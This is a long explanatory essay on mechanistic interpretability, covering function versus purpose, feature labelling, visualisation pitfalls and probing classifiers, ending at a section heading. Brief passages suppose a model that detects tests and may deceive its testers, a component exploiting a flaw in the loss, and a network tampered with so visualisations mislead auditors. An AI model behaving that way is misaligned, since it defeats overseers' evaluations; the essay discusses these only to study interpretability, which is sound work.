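# Inferring what the parts of a neural network do from test inputs, and the limits of inferring intent from behaviour

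## What it means to say what a part of a network does or is for

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that govern those steps. Engineers choose the network's layout and a measure of its error, called the loss, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights, often billions of them, to reduce the loss. Nobody decides during training what any particular part will do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out afterwards by giving the trained network chosen inputs, recording or changing its internal activity, and observing the output.

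Researchers' findings about a neural network usually reach other people as short sentences, such as "this part detects French" or "the model meant to mislead its user." These sentences contain quite different kinds of claims, and an experiment that establishes one may have no bearing on another.

### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers, each of which works on the numbers produced by the layer before it. The smallest unit in a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, commonly one that turns negative totals into zero. The single number it outputs is its activation for the input given to the network. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, define a component as anything inside the network that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs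 an activation, so both a neuron and a whole layer are components.

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). For every token the network holds a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list. Attention heads do part of the adding. Each head gives a weight to every position in the text that it can draw on, and uses those weights to bring information from those positions to the current one. Blocks of ordinary neurons do the rest, working on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the list at any layer therefore equals the original input plus everything the components have added up to that point. Researchers can ask how much each component added.

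A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a quotation still being open. In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for the word "blue", which would be strongly active on that word and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation would push the output towards or away from blue things. But many real neurons respond strongly to several things with no obvious connection.

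A popular explanation for why one neuron responds to several features is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. If the activations of two neurons are plotted as a point on a plane, three features fit on that plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, but then the first neuron's activation goes up with one feature and down with the other two. A reading of any one feature also picks up interference from the others, which does little harm if the features rarely occur together. With thousands of neurons, a great many directions can be nearly at right angles to each other, which reduces the interference. An activation h is then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each a measures how strongly its feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat all of this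 as hypothesis. They cite work in which neurons came to represent several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and other work on features that do not lie along a single direction.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the directions' coefficients, as Cirillo and colleagues explain. The second penalty drives most coefficients to zero.

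### Five claims about a French unit

Suppose a researcher finds a unit (a neuron or a direction) that is strongly active when a language model processes French. The weakest claim is that the unit is selective, meaning that it tends to be more active on French than on other text. Even that claim requires recordings on a wide range of text, including text chosen to break the pattern. If every French sample is full of accented letters, the unit may be responding to accents. The researcher can check this by testing French typed without accents, or Portuguese typed with them.

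The unit carries information about whether a text is French if someone could tell from its activation whether the text is French. A unit can be selective for French and still carry little of this information. If it is active on 90% of French passages and 10% of all others, and 1% of passages are French, only about one in twelve of the passages that activate it will be French. A group of units can also carry information when none of them is selective on its own. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in which researchers could still decode details of a task from the population of neurons after leaving out the individually selective ones. The usual test for information in a neural network is a probing classifier, a small model trained to predict a property of the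 input from the activations.

A network may never use information that a researcher can extract from it. Hu and colleagues, who compare inference about networks with inference about brains, make this one of their central distinctions. In human vision, researchers can decode the category of a seen object across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their training task did not require. Showing that the French unit is causally relevant therefore requires an intervention. The researcher removes the unit's contribution (ablation) or changes it in some other way, then checks whether the output changes and whether performance drops more on French than on other text.

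A causal role is more specific. It is the operation that the unit performs. Suppose that ablating the French unit makes the model worse at predicting French. The unit might detect that the incoming text is French, which later layers then act on, or it might directly raise the probability of French words in the output. Both accounts predict this damage, but they make different predictions about translation. When the model reads French and writes English, a unit that detects incoming French should be active and removing it may hurt performance, while a unit that promotes French words should hardly matter. The predictions swap when the model translates from English into French. Hu and colleagues ask for this kind of test, in which the researcher states the supposed operation and works out which downstream quantities should change and which should not.

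The size of an effect alone is a poor guide to a part's role. A zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in its brain, but the bird recovers if they destroy the region permanently. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing disrupts other circuits downstream, which can make the region look more important than it is. In neural networks, removing an attention head can make it look less important than it is, because later components partly compensate for the loss.

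Correctly identifying what one part does still does not show how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an example from mice, in which neurons in both halves of a region of motor cortex are active while the animal prepares a movement. When experimenters silenced one half, the pattern of activity shifted but recovered rapidly once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both halves, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Evidently either half could hold the plan and restore the other, which the first experiment alone could not have shown. Researchers who study networks call such arrangements circuits, meaning subsets of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour.

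Hu and colleagues' scheme does not include purpose. If we say that the unit is there *for* recognising French, we are explaining why the network has such a unit, and that is a claim about the past.

### Two senses of "function"

Philosophers of biology have argued over a similar ambiguity since the 1970s. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only pumping is its function, but explaining why is not straightforward.

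Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defines a part's function relative to an analysis of some capacity of the system that contains it. For a part to have the function of doing F, it must be able to do F, and the analysis must adequately explain the system's capacity partly by that ability. For example, an assembly line can turn out a product because each worker or machine can complete a simpler task, and the function of each is the task that appears in the explanation. The heart functions as a pump because pumping helps explain how the circulatory system moves food, oxygen and waste around the body. Cummins accepts that if the heart's thumping helped explain some psychological disposition, the heart would function as a noise-maker relative to that explanation.

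On this account, any effect could count as a function, since any effect contributes to something. Cummins answers that an analysis is worth more to the degree that it explains a sophisticated capacity by simpler capacities of a different type, organised in a complex way. Explaining the throbbing sound of the whole circulatory system by the throbbing sound of the heart does almost none of this. A claim about the French unit's causal role is a claim about function in Cummins's sense, so it too is relative to the capacity being explained. The same unit may have one role in predicting French and another in translating it.

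Larry Wright (1973) instead tied a thing's function to why it is there. The heart is there because it pumps blood, not because it makes a noise. Cummins objected that this "because" needed analysis as much as the word "function" did. Ruth Millikan's account, from her 1984 book, can be read as supplying that analysis. *Biofunctions* (Millikan, 2021) restates its conditions for an item to have a function. The item must be a copy, in a broad sense, of earlier items, and certain effects of those ancestors must have helped the lineage survive. There must also have been actual competitors that did worse because they lacked the trait that produced the effect. The heart's noise does not meet these conditions, because it is not what gave hearts their advantage.

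Unlike Cummins's sense of function, the historical sense allows for malfunction. On Millikan's account, a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing, because ancestral ears survived by doing so. In Cummins's sense, clouds have the function of producing rain within the cycle that refills the lakes, but a cloud that produces no rain has not failed at anything. Millikan regards both notions as legitimate and thinks the trouble comes from confusing them.

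### Whether training can give a component a purpose

The selected function of a network component would be the effect for which training kept or strengthened it. Training mostly works by gradient descent. At each step the procedure takes a sample of the training data and computes, for every weight w, how the loss L would change if w were slightly larger. It then moves w a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

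w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After a great many steps, a weight has its final value largely because of the effects that it and the weights around it had on the loss.

That looks much like selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat it that way in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss. According to *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), the weights' random initial values supply the variation, and gradient descent amplifies the useful patterns among them. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the more concrete example of a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. Such a model may develop internal states that track the position on the board because tracking it improves the model's predictions.

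One of Cummins's objections to evolutionary explanations does not apply to gradient descent. Cummins argued that an organism has an organ because its genetic plan specifies that organ, and that plans change by mutation, which happens regardless of what the organ does. Selection can remove bad plans but cannot change them. (Millikan suspects that this argument is wrong even about biology, since a trait that helped an animal's ancestors reproduce is part of the reason the animal exists.) Gradient descent does change the plan, in this case the network's weights, and it moves each weight in a direction that depends on that weight's effect on the loss.

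A network meets Millikan's conditions less well, though, because training usually alters a single network repeatedly. There is no population in which copies with a French unit outlast copies without one. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) addresses a related objection, that the gradient biases variation whereas mutation is random. It still counts gradient descent as cumulative selection, on the ground that including biased search does little harm. That may be right for a general theory of adaptation, but it is a decision about how widely to apply the term, and it doesn't address the lack of competing copies.

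A harder problem is to say which effect training favoured. The French unit lowered the loss by improving predictions of the next token, but training could have strengthened it for detecting French or for detecting that words like "le" and "est" tend to occur together. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* leans towards the second kind of answer for models that have only learned to predict text. It argues that their features represent co-occurrence statistics, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs as people express them in text and annotations. The board game is an easier case for Coelho Mollo and Millière, because the position determines which moves are legal, while ordinary language has no such clear link between the next word and the state of the world. Some of what a trained network contains may have no selected function. Gradient descent changes all the weights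 together, so a response that does not help lower the loss can develop alongside one that does, just as the heart makes noise while pumping blood.

There is also a dispute over whether a component's history should matter to its function at all. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recalls Donald Davidson's Swampman, an imaginary being physically identical to an ordinary person but with none of that person's past. A file of random numbers that happened to match a trained network's weights would be a similar case. Its French unit would respond to French, carry the information and affect the output just as the original does, yet it would have no selected function. Experiments on the finished weights alone would give identical results for both, so they cannot establish what a component was selected for. That evidence has to come from training. A researcher might examine copies of the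 network saved at earlier stages, or repeat the training while blocking the supposed effect to see whether the unit still forms. The answer may also depend on the stage of training. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that things acquire new functions when people put them to new uses, as Play-Doh did when it went from wallpaper cleaner to toy, and later training could give a component a new function in the same way.

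*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes defining function by how people use a system rather than by its training history. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, whatever task it learned in training, and each component has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes. The engineers need not know that the component exists. Roman builders did not know that minerals in their concrete formed plate-like structures that resist fracture, but the minerals still had the function of resisting fracture because the builders wanted concrete that would survive in seawater. The proposal preserves the notion of malfunction, and it suits researchers who want to know why a system fails at its present job. It is less helpful when what training rewarded differs from what the deployers want. A component that training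 strengthened because it exploits a flaw in the loss may contribute nothing to what the deployers want. On this account it then has no function, though a safety researcher would want to know what it is there for.

### Intent and the whole system

Someone acts with intent when they act to bring about an outcome, based on what they believe. A wrong answer given by mistake may use the same words as one given to mislead.

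The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to attribute beliefs and goals to a system without looking inside it. A person playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program. They can do so far more quickly by assuming that the machine wants to win and knows the position, and working out what such a player would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he held that a system really has beliefs and goals if the strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. Critics find that too generous, because even a thermostat qualifies to a small degree, since it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is colder.

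Predicting a system's behaviour with the intentional stance does not reveal what any of its components does. An opponent can predict two chess programs equally well by assuming that both want to win, even if the programs have nothing in common inside. Often more than one goal predicts the same moves, in which case the behaviour does not settle even the goal. Knowing a component's function does not settle the system's intent either. Functions in Cummins's sense belong to parts of a containing system, whereas intent, where there is any, belongs to the whole system, so the French unit can have a function without wanting anything. Suppose researchers established that training had strengthened a unit because it detected signs of a test. They would know what the unit was for, but not whether the system, on detecting a test, set out to deceive the testers or simply took more care.

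## Recording which inputs activate a component

To test whether a component is selective, researchers can run inputs through the network, record the component's activation on each one, and look for what the inputs with high activations have in common. This does not require altering the network. The inputs may come from an existing collection, from a series in which the experimenter changes one property at a time, or from a search for inputs that activate the component most.

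### The strongest examples in a collection

The most common method needs only a large collection of text or images. The researcher runs all of it through the network, sorts the inputs by how strongly they activate the component, and examines the top ten or twenty. If all of them are French recipes, the researcher labels the component "French recipes".

The top examples may share something besides the property that raised the activation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, attributes many of the method's faults to its reliance on correlation. The top examples may also differ from the other inputs that activate the component. Suppose a unit is active on 20,000 passages out of a million, as follows.

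| Kind of passage | Number of passages | Activation on each | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French recipes | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Other French text | 1,900 | 5 | 9,500 |
| Accented words in other languages | 18,000 | 2 | 36,000 |

The hundred examples that activate the unit most strongly are all French recipes, but recipes supply only about 2% of its total activation, and French text as a whole supplies 23%. Most of what later layers receive from the unit comes from accented words in other languages, which someone reading only the strongest examples would not see.

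*Circuit Insights* (2025) describes the same problem in sparse-autoencoder features, whose labels depend largely on which pattern fills the top examples. Sampling the whole range of activations is a partial remedy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten of the strongest examples of each feature and five more from each quarter of its non-zero activations. It also tested the resulting labels on passages where the feature was inactive but a similar feature was active, which is harder than telling active passages from random ones.

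### The illusion in BERT

Even a clear pattern in the top examples may reflect the collection they were drawn from rather than what the component does. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces at a marker placed before the sentence, and treated each number as a neuron.

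Neuron 221 looked easy to interpret at first. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about what a song meant. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with a date and described a historical event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four datasets with 624,712 sentences in all:

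- 164,246 questions from Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 items from a random subset of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any property that the sentences in a set shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set held the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, the ten with the strongest activations along a random direction in activation space, or ten picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not how the sentences were chosen.

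Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets (80%) and in 4 of the 29 random sets (14%), so the patterns were not just a result of the annotators searching for them. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, whereas a neuron with a single meaning should have shown one. Random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 sets (82%).

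Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a test without annotators. For 915 words and word pieces common in all four datasets, they sorted the sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent across the fifths. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% did in all four. Chance would produce far fewer, since a random ordering gives a steady trend in any one dataset just 1.7% of the time. Some neurons in BERT therefore do track something general, but reading their top examples is a poor way to identify what that is.

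The paper gives three causes. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, using the sentence's 768 numbers, so the sentences that activate a component most strongly in each dataset come from different regions of activation space.

The second cause is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar content. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and share a topic, even if sentences further along that direction are not generally more about that topic. In support of this, the top sentences more often resembled one another as near neighbours do when annotators had seen a pattern in them than when they had not. This clustering would also explain why random directions looked so meaningful.

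Annotator error is the third. One annotator found patterns at a rate of 0.56 per set and another at 1.6 per set.

Bolukbasi and colleagues considered whether a few odd sentences caused the illusion, because the most outlying 1% of Quora questions supplied 48% of the top examples from that dataset. The illusion persisted without these outliers. The annotation covered few neurons, all in the final layer, and the authors checked earlier layers only informally. Still, their advice to repeat the test on several datasets takes little effort to follow.

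### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

Annotators have less room for imagination if researchers fix the list of possible patterns in advance. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for image networks. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, in which labels mark the pixels belonging to each of 1,197 concepts, among them colours, textures, parts and objects. A unit in these networks produces a map of activations over the image. For each unit k, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. The area above the threshold, M, is where the unit is strongly active. They compared it with the area L that people had labelled as concept c:

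IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over the images. The score is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept when the score exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the unit's highlighted area and the label each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of eight pixels is enough. They report that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

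Human raters accepted 71% of these labels for the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% of these labels and 82% of the human-written ones, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. A unit that is selective for something Broden has no label for will score badly, however selective it is. Because of the threshold, the score is also based only on the unit's strongest activations.

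Bau and colleagues used the score to test whether single neurons are more meaningful than mixtures of neurons. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them. The network's output stays exactly the same if the next layer undoes the rotation, but the number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Concepts in that layer lined up with individual neurons much more than with arbitrary directions, whereas in BERT the two had looked equally meaningful. The two studies used different networks and different standards. The BERT annotators accepted any pattern in ten sentences, while Bau and colleagues required a unit to match one concept across a whole collection of images.

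### Changing one property at a time

Natural examples differ in many ways at once. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in a single respect, such as the French sentence with and without its accents. If the activation changes between the two inputs, that difference caused the change.

When a property comes in degrees, researchers plot a tuning curve, which shows how a component's activation changes with that property. Neuroscientists have long used tuning curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses them to study neurons in an image network that are active where fine texture meets coarse texture. The researchers generated artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. These neurons can be active where the texture changes and there is no edge, but they are often active at the edges of objects, so someone who tested them only on photographs might mistake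 them for edge detectors.

A tuning curve holds only when everything else stays at the values the experimenter chose. *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022), a study of neurons in the brain's visual system, treats each classic tuning curve as one slice through a landscape with many more dimensions. The experimenter also has to think of the right property to vary.

### Synthesising an input

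Feature visualisation does not require a guess about the property. The researcher starts from an image of random noise and changes its pixels to increase the activation. In its basic form the method looks for

x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where a(x) is the component's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search uses gradient ascent. It works like the gradient descent used in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change, each moving a little in the direction that increases the expression.

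According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to the method, a search without the penalty produces images full of fine-grained noise that strongly activate the neuron but show nothing recognisable. Researchers can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns survive. Restricting the search with a second model that has learned what photographs look like gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model.

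The method is better than top examples at leaving out things that merely accompany the cause in photographs. But a single image can still give too narrow a view of what activates a neuron. The image for one neuron showed what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers added a term that rewarded several images for differing from each other, some had no eyes, only the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For another neuron, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars.

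Text is harder to search because there is no gradual path from one word to another. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, searched over arbitrary vectors instead of words. The vectors they found activated neurons to an average of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most activating real word, but did not resemble words. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Bäuerle and Wexler, in *What does BERT dream of?*, pushed the search towards real words and often ended with lower activations than those of the ordinary sentences they had started from.

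The best recent results come from training a language model to write text that activates a component. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing passages that produce activations along a chosen direction in another model. Anyone can check such a passage by running it through the model under study. With eight passages per feature, they activated 89% of the sparse-autoencoder features held out of training, and for 30% they exceeded the strongest activation found in their corpus.

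### When the synthetic image misleads

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a visualisation can be entirely unrelated to what a unit does on photographs. They took an ordinary image classifier with one unit for feathers and another for donuts, and added a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualisation, which is easy because the search starts from noise. They then built a new unit that can copy either the feather unit or the donut unit. On a photograph, the added classifier's output pushes the donut path below zero, where the network's fixed rule turns it off, and the new unit copies the feather unit. On a synthetic image, the feather path is turned off instead, and the new unit copies the donut unit. Visualising the new unit therefore produces a donut, though on photographs the unit responds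 to feathers and ignores donuts.

They did this to the entire last layer, and the network's accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second trick added units that are inactive on photographs and become active only at the unusually high activations that visualisation produces. It made all 512 units in one layer of another network yield almost the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

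These results require tampering with the network, so they matter mainly to an outside auditor who must take a model as its developer supplies it. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a normal network, comparing the activations that visualisations of its output classes caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the same classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were about as different from those for real cats as the activations for a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza were. The similarity rose only towards the final layers. A visualisation may therefore correctly show which class an output unit represents but still be poor evidence of how the network gets from a photograph to that class.

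Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. If we know only a unit's highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and the inputs that produce them, we can predict its activation on a new input with an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2 by always guessing the midpoint. For neural networks in general, no method that relies on those two extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could have the same extremes and behave quite differently on other inputs. This limit applies to the worst case. Units in trained networks may be more regular, but a researcher would need other evidence to know that. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

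### Labels written by language models

All these methods require someone to look at the examples and name what they have in common, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to do this. They showed it passages with a neuron's activation on each token, and it wrote a short description of the neuron. Given only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on a set of passages. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

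OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. More than 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI pointed out that the labels describe only what activates a neuron. A neuron that is active on full stops could be counting sentences or signalling that the next word needs a capital letter.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored 0.8 or more. They wrote sentences containing things that fit each label, and separately collected text that activated the label's neuron. The neurons were active on 64% of the things that fit their labels (precision), and 50% of what activated them fit the labels (recall). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and was also active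 in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, labels with higher original scores were no more accurate.

The original test used ten passages for each neuron, five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", half of the label is wrong. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.05%, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score.

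Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels could be used to find neurons that affect the output. They ran the model on one input while giving certain neurons the activations they have on another. If neurons labelled as representing years do carry the year, a model completing "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2001 when those neurons are given their activations for the year 2000. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did much better, so the layers held usable information that the researchers could not locate using the labels.

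### Labels for sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers have since moved from single neurons to sparse-autoencoder features, and the title of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) indicates the scale. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) labelled and scored 540 language-specific features, much like the French unit, for only about $50.

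Scores for individual labels are unreliable, however. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the arbitrary choices in the procedure, including which text it draws on and which examples it happens to sample. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²(between features) / [σ²(between features) + σ²(within a feature)]

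A value above 0.75 would be good. When only the random sample of examples changed, the value for the simulation score that Bills and colleagues introduced was about zero. On a simpler test, in which a model judges whether a whole passage activates the feature, the value was 0.18 for one language model and 0.07 for another. The ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores changed much less, so reporting only the average hides the problem. Rewording a label had little effect on most of the measures.

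A label can also be accurate without being specific. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.76 for labels of features in models that control robots, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One label scored 0.42, slightly worse than chance. Another scored 0.97, but labels for other features reached 0.92 on the same feature, because several features on that task had similar descriptions. Each score is based on only 24 video clips, and the researchers treat individual labels as hypotheses.

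A direct way to expose a bad label is to write new text that fits it and check whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of bad labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. Text written to match the label "web development instructions" did not activate its feature at all, while text about particular objects in the programming language Dart activated it strongly. A feature labelled as detecting third-person singular verbs was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. The researchers chose these examples to demonstrate their own method, so the examples don't indicate how common such errors are.

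Bad labels cause problems when other researchers treat them as correct. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a manual review of 100 explanations that an automatic judge had scored as completely wrong. The reviewers attributed 43.5% of the failures to poor reference labels and 27% to the model that wrote the explanations.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model label features from their synthetic passages. The labels were worse than those based on ordinary corpus text, even though the synthetic passages often activated the features more strongly. This may be because the synthetic passages were less varied.

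### Curve detectors

In the most thorough study of this kind, *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue that ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 each detect curves at a particular orientation. Many of the images that most activated the neuron they studied in detail were of clocks, so those images alone could have suggested a different function.

They therefore sampled images from the full range of its activations, and one of them sorted more than 800 by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations went with clear curves at the right angle, and weak ones with curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. The neuron was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. When they weighted each activation by how often it occurs, as in the table of French passages, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They interpreted the remainder as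 the result of labelling mistakes and noisy images, and when they displayed which parts of an image had contributed to the activation, many of the supposedly unrelated images did contain faint curves.

Feature visualisation also produced curves every time, even with an added term that rewarded variety. When the researchers rotated images, each neuron's activation faded as the next one's rose, and together the neurons covered nearly all orientations. The researchers then drew artificial curves, some of which raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference. Angles produced weaker activations, which grew as the corner became rounder. In a follow-up paper, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to detect curves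 the way they thought InceptionV1 did, and its neurons had tuning curves similar to InceptionV1's.

These results are convincing together because the tests have different weaknesses. Clocks may be over-represented in photographs, but that cannot affect a drawing of a single arc. The hand-sorted images were photographs, so they avoid the risk that a visualisation results from some quirk that never occurs in photographs. Separate errors would be unlikely to all point to curves at the same orientation.

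The neurons are not perfect detectors, since barely visible changes to a drawing could shift their activation by several standard deviations. The work also took Cammarata and colleagues months, although they had expected it to take a week. Curves are unusually convenient to study because a computer can draw one at any chosen angle and radius, whereas nobody can adjust how French a sentence is with the same precision.

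## Reading information out of activations with trained classifiers

The study of curve detectors started with particular neurons and identified what activated them. A researcher using a probing classifier starts instead with a property, such as whether a text is in French, and looks for information about it across all of a layer's activations at once.

### Building a classifier

The researcher needs inputs with labels, for example 10,000 sentences marked as French or not French. They run each sentence through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the list of numbers h at a chosen layer. They then train a classifier on these recordings. The usual choice is a linear one:

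p = softmax(Ah + b)

Multiplying h by a table of weights A and adding b gives a score for each label, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only A and b. With two labels, this amounts to finding one direction in activation space and a cut-off along it. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences left out of training.

That accuracy should be compared with a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier on BERT's activations to label words that belong to the names of people, places and so on. It was right 93.5% of the time, but always guessing the most common label would have been right 86.1% of the time.

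The classifier's average loss L allows a more exact statement. If H(Z) is the uncertainty about a property Z before anyone sees the activations, then the information I that the activations carry about it satisfies

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

as Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains. If half the sentences are French, H(Z) is one bit, and an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the language. The bound works in one direction only. When a classifier fails, the information may still be there in a form that this kind of classifier cannot extract.

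Success on held-out sentences is also weak evidence that the classifier will work on other kinds of text. As with a single unit, the classifier may be responding to something that accompanies French in the collection, and testing it on held-out sentences from the same collection will not reveal the mistake. This matters most when people want to use a classifier to detect something like deception, because the cases they need to catch may look unlike the training examples.

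### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task from them. The classifier's accuracy then reflects its own ability to learn the task. For example, a French sentence contains everything needed to recognise it as French, so a large enough classifier could learn to recognise French on its own.

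To measure that ability, they used a task with meaningless answers. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a classifier can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang then computed

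selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

This is a property of a classifier and has nothing to do with the selectivity of a neuron.

A linear classifier scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a difference of 26.0 points. A classifier with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on parts of speech may therefore come from its greater power to memorise and combine clues. The larger classifier also tended to label words such as "Systems" and "Operations" in company names as plural names, which the linear classifier did much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a name and signs of a plural separately and combined them itself. Cutting the hidden layer to ten neurons raised the difference to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by only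 0.1 points.

The control task can also change how layers compare. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's accuracy may be higher only because individual words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal model for the task simply memorises each word's label. The paper proposes a different baseline. The choice of baseline seems to matter less than this argument suggests. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) showed that the two methods have the same error apart from irrelevant terms, and found that they largely agree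 in practice. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline in 2026. But a classifier can pass this test by extracting information that the network never uses.

### Information that the task does not require

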